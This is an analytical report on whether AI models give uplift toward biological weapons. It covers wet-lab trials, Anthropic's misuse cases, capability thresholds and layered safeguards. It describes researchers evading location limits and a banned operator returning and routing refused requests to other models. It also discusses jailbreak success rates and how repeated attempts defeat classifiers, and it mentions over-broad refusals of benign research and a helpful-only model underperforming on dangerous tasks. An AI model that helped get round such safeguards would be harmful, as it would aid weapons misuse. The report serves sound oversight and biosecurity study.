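Differences between people mattered at least as much as access to AI. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, while being in the LLM group multiplied the odds by about 1.8. In RAND's planning study, too, the differences between teams were larger than the effect of an LLM. The average effect of an LLM is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the most capable people in a group, who are the most likely to finish.

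The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the trial's three funders and had a representative on its advisory board. Staff from several AI developers also helped with the design. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and public registration and blind assessment made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In an earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, AI appeared more useful, but only ten people took part. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The work took about three days.

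On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, the total with the model rose to four. The paper reports a total of three for the internet group, but also reports that only one person in that group succeeded on each attempt, which would make the total two.

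When participants got stuck, an expert offered them help. This let the researchers see how people coped with every part of the task, but it removed one of the main difficulties a novice would face alone. The final success rates are therefore weak evidence of what either group could have done without the expert, and the pilot is more useful for showing how people use AI in the laboratory.

In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and audio. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. People also found the video and audio distracting and went back to reading text. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed the work.

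Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how AI helps people rather than seek statistical significance, because participants vary too much and large trials are impractical. The Active Site trial shows that a large trial is possible, but it supports their concern about statistical power. They also recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI. Such tasks can detect a huge effect, but they would miss a modest one because almost nobody in either group would succeed. Tasks that about half the control group can complete are better for measuring a modest effect.

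### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The models in the Active Site trial were among the best available on biology tests, but they helped little, partly because they were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA assembly task, participants with LLMs asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones.

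Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent. They conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. If many novices failed because they followed bad advice, more accurate models could remove part of the barrier even if they cannot teach manual skill.

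Novices were also ill-equipped to notice the errors. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using precise technical terms and including the relevant details. A model can answer these questions correctly and still be of little use to a beginner, who has to work out what to ask, decide which details matter and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that these difficulties may be why novices gained little from AI while trained scientists have worked successfully with it on research.

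Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Forty percent never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model diagnose the problem. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and people may have used the models more when they were struggling.

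Written tests don't cover the handwork. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, presumably because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to think that the models helped them less, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so these changes probably reflect experience with the models more than the difficulty of the work.

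Better models can fix wrong answers, and training can help people use the models better. A lack of manual skill is harder to fix in either way, although video, cameras and augmented reality might help. The trial did not separate the effects of these problems, so it cannot show how much uplift would rise if developers solved only one of them.

### Newer models, better training and robots

Models have improved since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A newer model chose the right materials and method where an older one had chosen wrongly. This is direct evidence that the 2025 result is out of date, but the analysis covered only the advice, and nobody followed it in the laboratory.

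*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an analysis that downplays the need for tacit knowledge and reports that leading models could accurately guide a user through making a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance would remove one cause of failure in the Active Site trial, but the analysis does not show how many novices could follow such guidance.

Better training could also increase uplift. Hong and colleagues, whose participants had only four hours of training for eight weeks of work, acknowledge that their trial may underestimate what more practised users could achieve. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the novices were not using all of the models' ability, and better training could help users do so.

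Robots can reduce the need for manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments. In the first, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. In the second, a system that combined AI with a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do. In the third, a system that helped plan gene-editing work enabled junior researchers to carry out successful experiments. All three took place in well-equipped laboratories, and junior researchers are not novices. Robots also require money, maintenance and access to specialised equipment, which could be obstacles for a small group.

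### What laboratory trials can tell policymakers

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, discussed its policy implications in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He considers the result informative because it surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which researchers had previously disagreed about. If a later trial found a gain of 15 percentage points, policymakers could judge it against that baseline.

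Trials of this kind are slow. A team of four spent more than a year on this one, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti therefore proposes quick tests of each new model, plus large trials about twice a year to check whether scores on the quick tests still predict what people can do. He adds that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, so a trial that finished after its release would come too late.

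The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another widely used biology test. According to METR, most of the cost is fixed, and finding people who can organise such a study is a bigger obstacle than money. A written test, unlike a trial, is cheap to run again on a new model. But models may outscore the experts on it within months, after which a higher score is little evidence of whether they are safe.

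Righetti warns against treating a trial's results as conclusive, because they depend on both the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. Even if the model doesn't change, people may become better at using AI, and other companies may build tools that make the model more useful. He also advises developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to build.

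The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed forecasters, who associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their answer implies that they did not expect the likelihood of an outbreak to rise in proportion to laboratory skill. The same answer would follow if a quarter of the existing risk depended on the ability the trial measures, because multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently.

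### What nobody has measured

The Active Site trial remains the only large randomised test of AI's effect on novices in a biology laboratory, and the newest models it tested date from August 2025. No comparable result exists for 2026 models. They score higher on tests and give better advice, so greater uplift is plausible, but the trial showed that experts can badly overestimate how much a high-scoring model will help a novice.

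There is even less evidence about people with training. If they gain more than novices because they can judge a model's answers better, the novice trials could miss the group that AI helps most. METR notes that this is difficult to test because experts are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define, and work on dangerous subjects requires closer oversight.

The trials also cover only part of the execution stage. Active Site provided the building, equipment and materials for its trial, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one process. It also chose a virus that cannot reproduce on its own and is simpler to make than at least one familiar disease-causing virus. Success rates for harder work could be much lower, with or without AI.

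No published trial has measured whether AI helps people produce a biological agent on a larger scale or release it, and researchers could not safely or ethically run a trial that resembled a real attack. They can test harmless substitutes for some of the skills involved, but must then judge how far the results apply to the real tasks.

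## Who has been found using AI for work that could support biological weapons?

The main public evidence on who is trying to use AI for dangerous biology outside research trials comes from Anthropic, which described five cases in September 2026. The people in all five were working scientists, and several had links to state or military institutions. There is no publicly known, confirmed case of a terrorist group or lone attacker getting useful help from AI with a biological weapon, although police in India have investigated one alleged plot in which the suspects consulted chatbots.

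### Anthropic's five cases

The cases appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biology is one of the report's seven subjects, which also include hacking, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

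| Research subject | Institutional link | Claude's contribution | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Military research institute | Editing of later research documents | Blocked a grant application |
| Bird flu | Credible institution, not named | Study planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on weaker models |
| Poxviruses | State-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Did not block the work |
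| Venoms | State-supported programme | Help with a catalogue of venom molecules and a tool for optimising them | Allowed most of the work |
| Toxins | National research programme | Help with computer-based redesign and progress reports | Allowed most of the work |

The researchers had bypassed the limits on where people may use Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. It does not claim that the researchers intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, a Free Press Journal article that draws on New York Times reporting, says the company found no concrete instance of a scientist trying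 to use Claude for an outright harmful purpose.

Anthropic stopped only some of the misuse, although many headlines said it had "blocked" it. In the first case, an automated filter, or classifier, stopped the grant application. But the operator of the service that connected those researchers to Claude regained access within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same line of research. In the poxvirus case, Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

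In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier allowed most of the work because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The company says it banned those accounts for breaking its rules on location, so researchers doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept their access.

The bird flu case gives the clearest indication of how much Claude helped. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and that a stronger model would have helped much more. The project was at an early stage, but Anthropic thought the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

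In the five cases, Claude mostly helped with planning, design and writing. The virus researchers, at least, appear to have had their own laboratories and materials. A scientist who can run a high-containment laboratory can also write a grant application without AI, so the draft that took an hour is clearer evidence that Claude saved time than that it provided a new ability. Nobody compared these researchers with similar ones who lacked Claude, so the only estimates of uplift are Anthropic's own judgements.

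### Why intent is hard to judge

All five projects had a plausible peaceful purpose. Knowing which genetic changes help bird flu adapt to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The poxvirus application proposed to weaken the virus by removing a gene. The venom project aimed to find painkillers and other medicines.

Anthropic had particular reasons for concern in some of the cases. The first grant application presented the researchers as civilians but planned the work at a military institute. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic also points to Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist may therefore sincerely believe that a project is peaceful and still be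 contributing to a weapon.

This comparison explains why Anthropic did not wait for proof of bad intent, but it also shows how little a chatbot conversation can prove. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, has said users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon. If weapons scientists and vaccine scientists ask the same questions, investigators must rely on other signs, some of which are much more informative than others.

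Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of such projects serve a weapons programme. Anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve must get round its location rules to use Claude, whatever the purpose, so learning that a researcher did so would not change the estimate. A request to obscure the identity of a toxin is more informative. If half of the weapons projects and 5 percent of the innocent ones included such a request, the estimate for a project that included one would rise to about 9 percent. That would justify an investigation, but the innocent explanation would still be far more likely.

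The same ambiguity arises with specialised tools. In 2025, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained an AI system to predict how powerful neurotoxins interact with human cells, which could help develop antidotes. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising an analysis in the Guardian, reports that the US government raised concerns when Chinese researchers used parts of this work to build their own tool for designing toxins. The Chinese researchers said their only aim was to develop drugs.

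Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026), a CNN report, overstates this finding by describing all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 raised concern. The review looked only at activity connected with states, so it was not designed to find a cult or a lone attacker.

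Press coverage also blurred what the five cases show about the models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic wrote those words about its evaluations of the models. It concluded from the cases that researchers associated with certain states persistently seek out American models for dual-use work. It said explicitly that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude.

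### What misuse reports leave out

Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it says they are not typical misuse. Five such cases cannot show how common the problem is. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the company examined, how many it considered suspicious and how many of those it later cleared. They would also need an estimate of how many dangerous users it missed.

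A company can see only what happens on its own platform. In the first case, the operator took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic's account does not show how much those models helped. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may leave no record with any company. A cautious attacker has good reason to choose a model that nobody monitors, so misuse reports may be least informative about the attackers of greatest concern.

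Few other companies have published an account comparable to Anthropic's. According to Enikos, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says that some AI companies have taken measures against biological misuse but that most do not disclose what measures they have, if any. A developer that has published no cases may have found no misuse, not looked for it, or kept its findings private.

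Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's interpretation, because they do not have the researchers' names or documents. Withholding the researchers' identities was reasonable, since the company does not accuse them of intending harm. But without this information, independent biologists cannot judge how dangerous the projects were, and regional specialists cannot assess the alleged links to military and state institutions. The authorities that received information from Anthropic may be able to do both, but the public cannot see their conclusions.

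Anthropic stands to benefit commercially if its findings make it look vigilant. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn, and that it published the cases two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over what he saw as irresponsible AI development. However, Anthropic disclosed that a banned operator had quickly returned and that its classifier had allowed much of the work. These admissions deserve more weight than its claims of success because they do not flatter the company.

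### Criminal investigations

In 2025, Indian police investigated a doctor and several others over an alleged bioterrorism plot. The police alleged that the suspects had used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information on making the toxin ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian analysis that Enikos also used. Neither outlet reports a verdict.

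This is the only criminal case in Enikos's summary of the Guardian's evidence. Police and court records may contain others that have attracted little attention. Those records would still be incomplete, because the police might never learn of someone who asked a chatbot about a pathogen, got nowhere and gave up.

A conviction would not by itself show that AI had provided uplift. A suspect's questions can be strong evidence of intent, but to establish uplift, investigators would also need to show that the answers were correct, that the suspect used them, and that they added to what a search engine would have found. The alleged Indian plot involved a toxin, so it would be a poor guide to the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic even if a court accepted the police account in full.

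Transformer reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place. Eight months later, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, also said the danger had not yet materialised.

### MI5's warning and the experts' response

In his annual speech on threats to the United Kingdom, on 13 October 2026, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said that his service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The possible misuse he stressed most was AI's potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons", which he described as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

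Answering questions afterwards, McCallum described two risks. The first was that AI could give dangerous knowledge to people with relatively little skill if the models' safeguards failed. He said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons over the past 25 years but had found them hard to obtain. The second was that AI could generate pathogens nobody had seen before. He did not say how likely he thought either was.

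In October 2025, McCallum said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, but he cautioned against exaggeration, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. By 2026 he had singled out biological weapons as his greatest concern about AI misuse. MI5 had also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

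An intelligence service can learn of plots that never reach a court or a newspaper, so McCallum's statement that the biological danger has not materialised is better evidence than the absence of public cases. His warning about the future is harder to assess because he gave no evidence about particular models, groups or biological projects.

Several experts quoted after the speech stressed how much an attacker would need besides information. According to Enikos, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said the remaining obstacles include practical experience, equipment, materials, experimental testing and larger-scale production. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University said tacit knowledge had been decisive even for state weapons programmes.

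Martin Pacesa of the University of Zurich compared the problem to building nuclear weapons, where a physics graduate may be able to design a bomb on paper but cannot get the uranium. The comparison illustrates the gap between a design and a weapon but probably overstates how hard biological materials are to obtain, given the contrast Romero-Severson and colleagues drew between the two fields.

A month before the speech, Drew Endy of Stanford had similarly judged that today's chatbots, such as Claude, had a relatively limited net effect on current biosecurity risk, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He thought this could change as developers improved models built specifically for biological research.

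Lentzos regards organisations that already have scientists and laboratories as the more immediate concern, because AI adds to their existing expertise. The people in Anthropic's cases fit this description, but the cases are only weak evidence that such organisations are the main danger, because a scientist who works with Claude for weeks leaves a long technical record. If Claude refuses a novice's first few questions, the novice may stop using it, and Anthropic published no comparable account of novices.

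## How do developers test for the risk, and how well do their safeguards hold?

Before releasing a powerful model, leading developers test its knowledge of biology, study how much it helps people, and judge whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI now treat their strongest models as able to help novices with known biological weapons, although neither has shown that the models can. In outside tests, the complete set of safeguards has stopped dangerous requests that a single layer of safeguards let through. They also block some legitimate biology work, and they offer little protection once people can download a model and alter it.

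### From test scores to a release decision

Developers usually begin with written knowledge tests, which are cheap and easy to repeat on each new model. A model that scores far below experts probably can't help an attacker much. If a model scores well, developers turn to uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and assess its answers. At Anthropic, internal experts then write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision.

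Refusals complicate the tests because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual safeguards. Anthropic used one for its red-teaming and uplift trials of Claude Mythos 5. That version still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the dangerous tasks, though Anthropic thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

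Testers can also adjust the score for refusals. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its ordinary score is 50 percent. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, excludes refused questions, which would raise the score to 62.5 percent. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit, which would be 70 percent. Two accurate reports on the same model can therefore differ by many points.

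### The thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons.

| Developer | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential | CB-2: the model can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such a weapon |
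| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Critical: the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention |

A model would reach the CB-2 threshold if its help let a team that already has money and staff design, test, produce and release a new agent without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. The lower thresholds matter more for lone attackers and poorly trained groups. A well-funded cult with some scientists could fall between these thresholds, since it would have more skill than a novice but lack the specialists it needed.

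Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low or medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition depends on the expected harm as well as the user's skill, so to apply it the company has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

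Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Two models that fell short of "CB-2" may therefore have been measured against different standards.

### "Cannot rule out" and "shown to help"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give novices dangerous help. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Neither company had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model.

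The difference arises because a low score is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose that one in five new models could give a novice dangerous help, and that 95 percent of those models and half of the harmless ones score high on a knowledge test. A low score would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 2 percent, while a high score would raise it only to about 32 percent. The developer of a high-scoring model would lose its main reason for reassurance but could not conclude that the model was probably dangerous.

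Treating such a model as dangerous can still be the right decision. Laboratory trials take many months, and a company that waited for the results would have to either hold the model back or release it without strong safeguards. But the precaution does not prove that the model provides uplift. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices from mid-2025 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that laboratory studies may eventually change the company's precautionary judgement.

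By 2026, Anthropic assumed that its most capable models had CB-1 abilities unless it found compelling evidence that they did not. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22 percent. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Anthropic's threshold for a notable score is 0.80. In a test of whether it could design genetic material that would get past synthesis screening, it succeeded against at least one screening method for two of ten targets. Anthropic would have had even a low level of concern only if the model had succeeded for all ten.

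Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crossed the threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway, mainly because experts found the model strong and earlier, weaker models already had them. Individual test scores therefore had little influence on the decision.

### Anthropic's judgement on new weapons

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards and is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved users. The harder decision in June 2026 was whether the model reached CB-2. Anthropic concluded that it fell short but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

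The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from the crop-protection exercise, in which two teams of generalists outperformed every team with a specialist. Experts who tested the model also said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do.

Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics also gave Mythos 5 unpublished laboratory data and asked it to predict and design RNA sequences. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5 did better than three-quarters of them at design and better than 90 percent at prediction. The task involved no dangerous material, and Anthropic considers success necessary but not sufficient to show that a model could design something harmful.

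Two weaknesses counted most against CB-2. The model was good at combining published ideas but rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new. It also showed poor judgement about whole projects. It sometimes identified a flaw in a user's plan but carried out the plan anyway, and it underestimated how small errors would add up over many steps. Both are serious weaknesses in a substitute for a leading specialist.

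Anthropic gave two further reasons for caution about the high scores: AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and getting the best scientific results from a model still takes expertise in both the science and the use of LLMs.

Anthropic expected the model to help well-resourced expert teams develop a new biological weapon faster and with a materially better chance of success. It also thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It judged the resulting catastrophic risk to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

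Anthropic applied different standards of proof to its two thresholds. Uncertainty was enough for it to treat the model as dangerous at CB-1, but with similar uncertainty at CB-2, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. One explanation is that the safeguards for CB-1 already existed, while declaring CB-2 crossed would have had greater consequences for the release. Anthropic still responded to the uncertainty by adding filters that restrict advanced biology research in Fable 5 and offering the full abilities only to vetted users, so the practical protection was stronger than the label "not CB-2" suggests.

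The filters cannot help if someone steals the model. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the version without safeguards, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority. A terrorist group would be much less likely to steal the model, but could benefit if a state or criminal passed it on.

Anthropic reached the same overall result for two later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and in September it said the same of Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It did not classify the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 this way in June, judging that the model would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

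### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and treated it as High in biology. The company used four written tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
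| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its ordinary scores and three after the adjustment for refusals. The thresholds are imprecise. OpenAI tested 12 experts on the unpublished protocols and set the threshold at the score that about 80 percent of them did not exceed, so it depends largely on the best two or three. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because it thinks they may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

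On 30 October OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Astra but refuses fewer questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, it answered 47 questions correctly (78.3 percent), or 51 (85 percent) if refusals count as correct. The threshold is 48, so whether the model reaches it depends on how refusals are counted. One correct answer among the questions it refused would be enough. The result also suggests that Astra's adjusted score of 90 percent, or 54 correct answers, was somewhat too high.

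To test Astra against the Critical threshold, OpenAI had it predict how proteins and viruses would behave in experiments with unpublished results. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four tasks, including scores of 0.53 and 0.40 on two tasks with a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it describes them as preliminary.

These tasks require a model to predict the results of experiments that somebody else has designed. To develop a new weapon, people would also have to think of an idea worth pursuing. OpenAI tested this more directly in November, when it asked two leading experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used simple, open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026)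 quotes OpenAI's account that the experts found the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. OpenAI again rated the model High in biology, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic's experts had noticed the same weakness in Mythos 5. The two findings together are more persuasive than either alone because the companies tested different models with different people. But two experts asking brief questions cannot show what a specialist could get from a model over several months.

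### Grading their own work

Developers run many of the trials of their own models, set the thresholds, and decide whether the models have passed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's reliance on a few experts and notes that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The tests may also fail to measure the abilities that matter in an attack. Virologists' answers to questions about failed experiments are a reasonable guide to their skill, because they learned the answers by doing the work. A model can learn the answers from text, so the same score may be a much weaker guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help, as the laboratory trial suggested.

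Tests can also contain simple mistakes. OpenAI retired one test partly because some early versions of Astra had worked out a hidden detail of the task from the name of a software setting. In October it lowered Astra's score on a SecureBio test from 61.6 to 59.2 percent, Infobae reports, because Astra could search the web and the models it was compared with could not. Neither error changed a release decision. Both are known because OpenAI published them, and outsiders would have had difficulty finding them alone.

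The companies partly answer these criticisms in their documents. Anthropic says it combines automated tests, trials and outside experts so that its judgement doesn't depend on any single result, and both Anthropic and OpenAI apply safeguards before they have proof of danger. OpenAI warns that its evaluations are a lower limit on what a model can do, since someone may find a better way to use it. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive scores because models do worse in practice. Both points are reasonable, but the first raises the estimate of risk while the second lowers it, and readers cannot tell how much each affected the final judgement.

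The companies also have good reasons to keep some evidence private. OpenAI withheld the details of its exercise with the pandemic experts because the findings might draw attention to harmful ideas. But a trusted outside body could examine such evidence in confidence, so the need for secrecy does not explain why only the developer should judge it.

Outside testers already take part, but they usually have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and revised versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That was enough time to run existing tests and find a fault in the safeguards, but a new uplift trial would have taken far longer.

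### Refusals, classifiers and monitoring

Developers rely on several layers of protection. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers scan users' messages and the model's answers and can block either. Staff and automated systems look for suspicious patterns across an account's activity, and the company can ban the user. Anthropic pays people who report ways around its safeguards and has plans to respond quickly when someone finds one.

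SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why layered safeguards matter. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading synthesis screening, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused more often under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all along, so those safeguards would have protected the public even without the fix, at least against the requests tested.

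The episode also shows that a newer model can be worse at refusing than an older one. OpenAI said it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sister model after they became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Companies therefore have to repeat the tests for every release.

Anthropic published figures for an early set of classifiers in January 2025. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 percent. These figures show that classifiers can be effective with modest increases in refusals and computing costs, but they describe a prototype on a much older model, and later safeguards cover a wider range of biology.

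An attacker who can keep trying may get past safeguards that rarely fail. Suppose that refusal training fails against 10 percent of jailbreak attempts and the classifiers miss 5 percent of those that remain. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 200 succeeds on average, and someone who made 100 different attempts would have a 39 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI's test of repeated attacks reflects this, since a model passes only if it resists all of a set number of attempts.

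Monitoring can limit the number of attempts by helping the company identify and ban an attacker. If the company closed the account after ten attempts, the chance in this example would fall to about 5 percent. But the attacker may open another account, and in Anthropic's misuse cases a banned operator regained access within days. OpenAI has also trained Astra to be more cautious with users its systems have flagged as possibly high risk, which makes later attempts harder without banning the user.

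An attacker who needs help for weeks must get past the safeguards many times, unless they find a method that works on nearly every question. Finding such a method would do far more damage than getting a single harmful answer, and the average success rate in a test is a poor guide to how likely an attacker is to find one.

### Verified access and the cost to research

Because biology is dual use, a strict filter also makes a model less useful to scientists. When a biology question triggers the new classifiers in Fable 5's apps, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions triggers them. Anthropic admits that it put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch the model sooner, and it promised to improve the classifiers.

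SecureBio measures this trade-off with 542 prompts written by specialists. Some concern the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict for everyone. Others concern risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the rest are harmless or close to the boundary. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of benign prompts to about 57 percent, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

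Even after the improvement, the model failed to answer more than four in ten of the benign prompts. Some of these prompts are deliberately borderline, so most biologists would probably be refused less often in ordinary work. The improvement also shows that a company can change a model's behaviour after release without changing the model's name. A figure in a system card describes the safeguards only as they were on the day of the test, so SecureBio now repeats its tests regularly.

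Verified access can reduce the burden that safeguards place on legitimate scientists. The developer checks who the users are and gives approved scientists a version of the model that answers more questions. According to Infobae, OpenAI requires organisations that want to use GPT-Rosalind-6 to show that they have a legitimate life science mission, a credible use for the model and proper control over who can log in. The rules also require qualified staff to review the model's output before it influences experiments or other important decisions.

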